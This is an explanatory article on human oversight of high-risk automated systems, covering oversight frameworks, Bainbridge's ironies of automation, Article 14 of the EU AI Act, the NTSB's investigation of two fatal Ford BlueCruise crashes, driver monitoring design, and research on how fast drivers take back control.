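# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems: emergency takeover, accident investigation and responsibility

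## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated system?

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. For example, an AI tool might highlight a patch on an emergency patient's head scan because it has calculated a high probability of bleeding there. The radiologist on shift studies the patch, decides that it isn't blood and changes the tool's draft report. This may take a minute, but it requires the radiologist to spot the mistake, know enough to be confident about it, have the authority to overrule the tool and care enough to use that authority.

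Lawmakers increasingly require a person to oversee any AI system whose failure could seriously damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a system is a high-risk AI system, and the person whose job is to supervise it is the overseer. The safety driver in a test car is an overseer, and so is the police officer who checks a facial recognition match. Their daily work has little in common, so this section first explains what makes both jobs oversight.

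### Layers and aims

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a head-scan case to illustrate a general framework for oversight. It defines oversight as deliberate, which means that an organisation has to give someone the job, train that person and fit the job into its procedures. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong result has done some good, but this isn't oversight under that definition. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing someone to the job is not enough by itself.

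The framework has two layers. The task layer includes the search for bleeding, the AI tool, the clinicians who use it and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch over that work, any software that helps them, and the arrangements that give them time and authority. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then check the effect of their intervention. One person can fill several roles. The radiologist, for example, reads the scan as a clinician and checks the tool as an overseer. The two roles conflict on a busy shift, when the radiologist also wants to get through the list of scans.

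Oversight also differs in how quickly it acts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and changes the system or the way people use it. For example, a designer might notice that the tool's accuracy is declining and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports. Gaube and colleagues hold that effective oversight often needs all three. Someone who sees one scan at a time is unlikely to discover that the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another, because that pattern appears only when many cases are compared.

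Gaube and colleagues give three increasingly demanding aims for an overseer. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means finding inadequate behaviour that the system may not have signalled, and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so the overseer must also avoid overriding correct outputs. Suppose a tool reads 95 scans in 100 correctly. An overseer who corrects three of the five mistakes but overturns four correct readings lowers the number of correct readings to 94.

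### Deciding in advance, approving, watching

A person can exercise control at different moments. A hospital committee may decide in advance that an AI tool will read only adults' scans. A person may instead approve every action before the system takes it, or watch the system act by itself, with the power to step in.

In a non-binding guide for companies, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses the customary English labels "human in command", "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" for these arrangements. Many engineers use the last label for live supervision, but AESIA uses it for a system that acts fully automatically and whose results a person can reverse afterwards. This allows an official to correct a refused welfare payment, but it cannot undo a collision.

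AESIA generally recommends that a person approve each action a high-risk system takes. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts every dose the system proposes. The agency concedes that this is often impossible when a system takes a great many actions. A car that continuously corrects its steering is such a system, so real-time oversight on the road has to mean watching or standing by to take over.

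SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels based on this division of work. Carmakers and regulators in many countries use these levels, which are defined in SAE's standard J3016.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
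| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car at any moment |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives itself in set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and reaches a stable stop by itself if it has to | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

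The levels describe who does what, not how well the system performs, so a Level 2 feature may steer more smoothly than a Level 3 one. The overseer's job changes completely between these two levels. At Level 2 (partial automation), the driver has to detect errors with no prompt from the car. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may attend to something else but must be fit to take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to supervise it, though the company running it may still employ remote staff to advise it and may still need engineers to study how the whole fleet behaves.

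### What an overseer needs

Assigning someone to any of these jobs doesn't make them capable of doing it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning that some available action would change the outcome. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For software that scores university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a score and report the problem to the maker. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or making a decision that the workplace ignores by default. Unattractive options, such as stopping a whole production line, still count as real.

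The overseer also needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The paper calls this epistemic access. This knowledge may be incomplete as long as it is enough for the job.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Drugs or severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can the job itself. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off, even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control in this sense. Sterz and colleagues also hold that a reflex can be a real decision, as when a worker slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot would strike a colleague.

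Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who supervises an admissions system and marks down the applicants of colour whom it ranked highly. They also give the more ordinary example of a role conflict, in which a personnel manager's duty to invite only the best candidates can clash with the duty to police the fairness of the software that ranks them. Paperwork can also discourage intervention, since an overseer who must write a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand.

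Causal power, knowledge and self-control are also roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that power and knowledge are linked in practice. Participants acted as overseers in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Because these were participants' own perceptions, the result is better evidence of how overseers see their position than of how well they perform in it.

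The four conditions do not settle how much of each is enough. The knowledge needed to operate a stop button on a conveyor belt would be far too little for a reactor, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. Employers also cannot simply give overseers good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, adopts the same conditions and suggests that although designers cannot rule out bad motives, motivating and satisfying work may make better ones more likely.

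### Bainbridge's ironies

Four decades earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had given a reason to expect that overseers would lack these things. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers, she argues, regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which is an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest ones, often with little support for doing them.

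Those leftover tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Something has probably gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the operator lacks the extra skill and lighter workload that the situation requires.

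Knowledge also fades, since people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state, which takes time. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The first people to oversee automated plants relied on skills they had gained as manual operators, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never acquire those skills.

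Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task".

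That sentence, the most quoted in the paper, applies only to decisions that companies hand to a computer because human judgement is inadequate for them, though people sometimes read it more broadly. A radiologist who can read a head scan unaided is better placed to check a computer's reading, at least until the skill fades. Bainbridge also thought that operators could judge whether a computer's decisions were broadly acceptable, and proposed giving them a short period of hands-on control in every shift, having them practise on simulators, and designing machines to fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. These remedies are expensive, and the paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

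### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, makes human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty. It lists the categories of high-risk systems and covers their oversight in Article 14. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it for purposes that are not purely personal.

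Paragraph 1 of the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data.

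Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Before sale, the provider must build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the head-scan tool, the provider might build in a display of the tool's uncertainty and a control for rejecting its finding. It might also specify that a trained radiologist must confirm every alert. Only the hospital can supply that radiologist and decide how many scans the radiologist has to clear in an hour. Article 26(2) therefore obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

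Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This is the broadest duty on the list, and Sterz and colleagues criticize it for leaving much open to interpretation.

Next, the overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues find it odd to single out this bias, since exhaustion and hindsight bias can also impair judgement. To make the requirement concrete, AESIA suggests that the provider supply a "forced error" mode, for use only in testing and training, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. In the insulin example, the system proposes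 an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to reject it and give the right one. Staff who know they are being tested may well be more alert than usual, but a hospital still learns more from such a test than from handing out a leaflet about bias.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Sterz and colleagues point out that paragraph 4 does not mention the input, which can matter just as much. If someone has loaded the wrong patient's scan, even a careful reading of the output will not reveal the mistake.

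The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Bainbridge had already seen that reaching a safe state can be difficult. Automatic shutdown is the obvious solution where stopping is simple and inexpensive, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead.

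Article 14 covers two of the four conditions, knowledge and causal power, fairly well, and covers self-control partly. It barely addresses the fourth, the overseer's intentions, because it regulates what providers and deployers do. Its fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, and other articles cover logs and reports of serious incidents.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the systems in Annex III, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review, that law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.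 Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the article's wording.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The one on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, which the German standards body's project entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), dates to September 2026. The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, and is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still listed human oversight under another part of the series, together with logging and transparency. Providers that follow the finished standard can expect to be presumed compliant. However, as Sterz and colleagues explain, a court would still have to examine whether the oversight of a particular system was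 effective, and a standard based on Article 14's uneven list might not survive that examination.

### Green's objection

Some critics think requiring human oversight is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that a human must keep discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all assume people can supervise algorithms, and that the evidence contradicts this.

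The evidence Green reviews is directly relevant to the duties in Article 14(4). Automation bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to check the machine's output. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more when it is wrong. People who can override an algorithm often reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. There are exceptions, and Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green concludes that people cannot perform these duties reliably, not that they never can.

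The second step of Green's argument is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it does harm, because it makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 decision in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court knew the program might be wrong or biased, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its quality still apply. Requiring oversight also lets the agency that bought the system blame the employee who was supposed to be checking it.

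Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, first in trials with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's criticism concerns human judgement at the moment of a particular decision, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. Green's remedy includes continued monitoring of how staff use the algorithm, so it looks much like the systemic oversight that they recommend.

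Defenders of Article 14 can answer that it requires more than a person's presence. Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 as a threshold that oversight measures must meet. On that reading, approving a system's outputs without scrutiny is a breach. If nobody can supervise a system well enough to reduce its risks, the provider has also failed to meet the requirement, and Green's evidence becomes a reason to keep that system off the market. Green was also writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a non-binding recital, whereas the final Act requires them.

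This answer is persuasive as a reading of the text, but it does not show that oversight works in practice. Article 14 requires that overseers "are enabled" to understand the system, interpret its output and intervene, but it does not require anyone to demonstrate, with real staff and real errors, that they do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that regulators will find it hard to turn the requirement into something they can test. The answer also does not address Green's last point, that perfect oversight would only correct a system's mistakes. People who object to police facial recognition because it extends surveillance would object just as much if every match were right. The courts will have to decide how effective oversight must be, and they cannot begin until the duty takes effect in December 2027.

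## Can a person who only watches stay attentive?

Article 14 assumes that overseers can keep watching. Drivers who use partial automation already test that assumption. In early 2024, two such drivers in the United States failed to react to stopped vehicles ahead, and three people died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, examined both crashes together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report is unusually informative about the overseers because each car had a camera pointed at the driver's face. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation. On highways Ford has approved, BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), but they must still watch the road.

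### The two BlueCruise crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. In San Antonio, the car was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it approached a Honda stopped in the same lane. The NTSB couldn't establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

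BlueCruise had warned the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds he alternated between the central screen and the road, looking at the screen for four seconds in total and the road for one. His three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Another passage of the report gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest glance. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

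The second warning matters most here because it came when the Honda was already in view and there was still time to change lanes. He may have looked at the road in response, but he did not keep his eyes on it.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was travelling in a Ford at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both other drivers died. One had been standing beside the Elantra and the other had been getting out of it. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

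The monitoring software recorded the driver looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone, although investigators never got access to it and her records show no call or text at that moment. They estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though they could not tell how recently.

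She may have had little time to see the stopped cars. Another car had just swerved around them and could have hidden them from her. Even with a clear view, she would have had about 5 seconds at her speed, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

### Why neither car braked

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators it chose this because a sign or a bridge can look like a stopped car from far away, and braking suddenly for one endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such cut-off, but it requires strong agreement between radar and camera. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0, and braking requires 5.

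Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to respond to a stopped vehicle at high speed in the dark, and that its handling of false alarms was in line with the industry. This limit was known, and the owner's manual warned that the car might miss unlit vehicles at night, but the manual did not explain that cruise control ignores stopped vehicles above 65 mph. Sterz and colleagues would call this a gap in the overseer's knowledge. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity as a factor in San Antonio because the man had bought the car new and it had covered more than 11,000 miles. But experience can also mislead, since a driver who has seen the car slow for moving traffic hundreds of times has little reason to expect it to treat a stopped car differently.

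The NTSB attributed both crashes to a mix of causes. For San Antonio, it named the driver's distraction, which it traced to overreliance, meaning that someone uses an automated system without properly monitoring it or in conditions it was not designed for. The car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position also contributed. For Philadelphia, the NTSB named the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction and overreliance. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise work with the car's own speed limiter also contributed.

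Overreliance is an inference in both cases, because neither driver gave investigators an interview. The inference is more convincing for San Antonio, where the driver was sober and had nothing else obviously wrong. In Philadelphia, a drunk driver who was speeding and looking at a phone at three in the morning could easily have crashed in any car. Automation plausibly contributed by letting the driver keep looking at the phone while the car held its lane.

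Neither crash fits the decline in vigilance after half an hour that Bainbridge cited. The San Antonio driver had started the car less than half an hour before the crash. In Philadelphia, hands-free mode had been on for less than 90 seconds. Both drivers seem to have turned their attention to something more interesting, which people can do at any point in a journey.

### How a camera infers attention

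A driver monitoring system cannot observe attention, so it uses the direction of the eyes as a substitute. Ford's version works in these steps:

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face.
2. Software estimates the direction of gaze from the eyes and the position of the head.
3. It assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
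4. When the gaze leaves the windscreen, a timer starts. After 5 seconds the car shows a warning and usually sounds a chime. (If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds later.)
5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to walking pace or a stop.

The NTSB found two faults in this design, the first being that almost any glance at the road resets the timer. A single observation of 0.2 seconds is normally enough.

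Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 4 seconds and then at the road for 0.5 seconds throughout a journey. The timer never reaches 5 seconds, so the driver gets no warning despite looking away 89% of the time. With 4.8 seconds away and 0.2 seconds back, the share rises to 96%. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car travels more than 130 metres during each 4-second look at the screen.

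Such short glances do little to help a driver spot a hazard. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which a hazard appeared only after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often, while those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The San Antonio driver's last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, and the software rated him attentive throughout.

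The second fault is that the software measures the direction of the driver's gaze, not what the driver is looking at. Investigators tested this by having a volunteer in another Mach-E copy the Philadelphia driver's posture and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software classified the gaze as "Front Windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways. It correctly classified a gaze just below the windscreen as off the road. The phone was in the same direction as the road and out of view of the camera, which faces the driver from below.

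Better software could fix both faults, but a person can look straight at a hazard and still not act. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who noticed a hazard and expected the car to deal with it. Ford's camera was also not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

### How drivers behave with partial automation

Two crashes are weak evidence of how people usually drive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partial automation with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. The pooled differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

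The clearest effect was that drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). The road and simulator studies did not differ significantly, and there was no sign that journals had favoured studies with positive results.

Drivers also did slightly more secondary tasks, such as texting or using the radio, with a difference of 0.28. This came mainly from three simulator samples, where the effect was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and here Vasta and Biondi did find signs of publication bias. But in most of these studies, researchers were monitoring the drivers or had restricted their phones, which could easily hide this behaviour.

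Mental workload hardly changed (0.04, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.15). Reaction tests suggested that partial automation was slightly more work than driving. Questionnaires suggested it was less work, but that difference was not statistically significant, and bodily measures such as heart rate showed no difference. So the overseer still has work to do. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to relieve boredom, which brings their workload back to a comfortable level. This would explain why workload stays the same while drivers look around more, but their analysis does not test it.

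There is less evidence on how time and experience affect attention. Three studies found that reactions slowed faster over a drive with the automation on, while others found the opposite. In two studies, only drivers who had used partial automation before did more secondary tasks when using it. Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found that they did fewer secondary tasks when they could choose whether to use the automation than when researchers told them which mode to use. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate some of the problem.

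Watching is also harder when problems are rare. In an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB cites, people saw brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. As automation improves, it fails less often, and drivers also relax. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more non-driving activity with a carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its older one.

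The best available comparison gives no sign that partial automation prevents enough crashes to make up for drivers looking away more. In a 2024 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The NTSB reports that the study found no lower crash rate with partial automation, and that the institute concluded it was mainly a convenience. The study did not find that partial automation made crashes more common. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer hands-free systems.

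Raw crash counts can't show whether a person who only watches stays attentive. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to the US regulator and Ford 35, but the companies differ greatly in how they find out about crashes.

### Remedies

The obvious fix is to count glances over a longer period. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, already does this in its requirements for driver monitoring.

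| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under these rules, the driver in the example above would get a warning after 3 seconds. A driver who looked away for 2.9 seconds at a time, with the same half-second glances at the road, would reach the 10-second limit in less than 12 seconds.

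It is less certain that the rules would have saved the man in the Honda. The Ford driver's last looks at the screen were each shorter than 3 seconds, so only the running total of time spent looking away could have caught them. That total would have reset if he looked at the road for two full seconds after the second warning, and he looked away for only about four more seconds after that. The investigators could not establish how he divided his attention before the final five seconds.

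Escalating warnings have a similar weakness. BlueCruise's warnings become more insistent only if the driver keeps looking away, so both of the San Antonio driver's warnings were the mildest audible kind. A system that kept track of earlier warnings could have made the second much harder to ignore. But more warnings are not necessarily better. Mueller and colleagues (2025), whom the NTSB cites, studied cars that require hands on the wheel and found that drivers set off the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The drivers seem to have treated it as a routine reminder.

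A lockout would take the feature away from a driver who keeps ignoring its warnings. But switching off BlueCruise at the second warning in San Antonio would have handed the car to a distracted man eight seconds away from a stopped vehicle. Bringing the car to a controlled stop or refusing the next activation would make more sense. The NTSB did not ask Ford for such a lockout, but it repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. That would address the Philadelphia crash more directly than any improvement in gaze tracking.

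Other remedies depend less on the driver. BlueCruise works even if the driver has turned off automatic emergency braking, and the NTSB wants Ford to change this. That is sensible but would have made no difference here, because emergency braking was on in both cars and did not activate. Better braking would help more. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new vehicles to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake to some extent at up to about 90 mph. The investigators calculated that if a car doing 74 mph began full braking at the distance needed to stop from 62, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph, reducing the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%. But the standard sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph, so a carmaker could comply with weaker braking.

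In the Philadelphia crash, a limit on speed has the strongest case. Ford's cars can read speed limits and adjust to them, but this function is optional with BlueCruise, and drivers can set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. With that setting, the car could have gone through the roadworks at 65 mph even with the function on. At 45 mph, the driver would have had almost three more seconds to see the Elantra, and the car would have been within the speed range in which Euro NCAP had tested its emergency braking.

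Designers can also give the driver more to do. The NTSB cites research showing that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that holds its lane less precisely. This works only with hands on the wheel, so it conflicts with the hands-free driving that BlueCruise customers pay for.

Public ratings give carmakers a reason to adopt these measures. Euro NCAP requires eye-tracking for its top ratings. Since 2024 the IIHS has rated the safeguards on partial automation, and its testers try to fool the system by holding up a phone-shaped object or hanging a weight on the steering wheel. But a good rating only means that a system compares well with others. Both the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

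### Ford and the regulators

Ford's manual makes the driver responsible for "keeping your eyes on the road at all times". Ford also uses a camera to monitor the driver, where some competitors had relied on detecting hands on the wheel, and restricts hands-free driving to roads it has approved. The NTSB gave Ford credit for both measures but asked it to count accumulated glances, distinguish a phone from the road, warn drivers sooner, keep emergency braking on and tighten the speed settings. These requests apply only to new vehicles, not to cars already on the road.

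The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement. Its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, presented early results of its research on driver monitoring in November 2025 and told the NTSB that it has the expertise to write a standard by itself. In March 2026 the NTSB asked it to make effective monitoring compulsory in all new cars with partial automation. Congress had also ordered the regulator to issue a rule by November 2024 on technology to stop drunk driving. The regulator missed that deadline. It planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026 but gave no date for the rule.

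## How fast can a person take back control?

With conditional automation, a driver who is reading or watching a film may have only a few seconds to start driving again after the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time is the time from that request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first effective control action. Carmakers have to estimate it to decide how early the car must issue the request.

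### From the warning to a steady car

A takeover has several stages, some of which overlap. Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the car sounds a chime ahead of roadworks.

1. She notices the chime and realises what it means.
2. She looks up at the road.
3. She puts down the tablet and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals.
4. She works out where the lane closes, how fast the traffic ahead is moving and what is behind her.
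5. She brakes or steers.
6. She steadies the car on its new course.

Most experiments stop timing at stage 5. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual threshold as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. A driver can do either without completing stage 4. Someone who sees a barrier and swerves after 1.5 seconds gets a better time than someone who checks the mirror and changes lanes after 4 seconds, even if the first driver swerves into a van.

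Besides speed, researchers measure the quality of a takeover, including how hard the driver brakes or steers and how close the car comes to a collision. Several experiments have found that drivers who are short of time or mentally overloaded can respond quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. Steadying the car can take much longer than the driver's first action. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable steering.

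### Averages from 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the main source of numbers. This meta-analysis of 129 studies contains 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is an average for a group or a condition, so the range does not show how slow the slowest driver was.

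Drivers took back control much faster in urgent situations. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or researchers had told people to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable risk or at least 15 seconds to spare. Drivers holding a device took 3.61 seconds on average, compared with 2.54 seconds for the rest. But these groups came from experiments that also differed in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects. The model's baseline is a driver in a Level 3 car who gets an urgent request with a sound while looking at something they aren't holding, and who has no other traffic to consider.

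| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

In experiments that compared the same task with and without a handheld device, holding the device slowed takeover by 1.33 seconds on average, more than the model's estimate. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind slowed drivers down, and that those also occupying the hands slowed them more. For a fast takeover, watching a film on the car's own screen is therefore better than playing a game on a phone.

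Practice also helped, with drivers about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. A car owner whose last takeover was months ago may not have that advantage.

### Why more time makes drivers slower

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and when the car reaches its limit, such as an obstacle or the end of the lane markings. In experiments that compared a longer budget with a shorter one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the longer budget.

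Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can act and how fast they want to, so this is not an argument for short budgets. A driver with 15 seconds does not need to act within two, and can use the time to check the mirrors and sit up properly. They cite an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018) in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, though nothing suggests that those drivers couldn't have done it sooner.

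The time left after the driver takes over is more informative. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four time budgets at 60 km/h, and Liang and colleagues reproduce their results. The last column shows each budget minus the mean takeover time.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

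When drivers had 15 seconds to take back control instead of 3, they took one second longer to do so, which left them 11 more seconds to understand the scene and steer smoothly.

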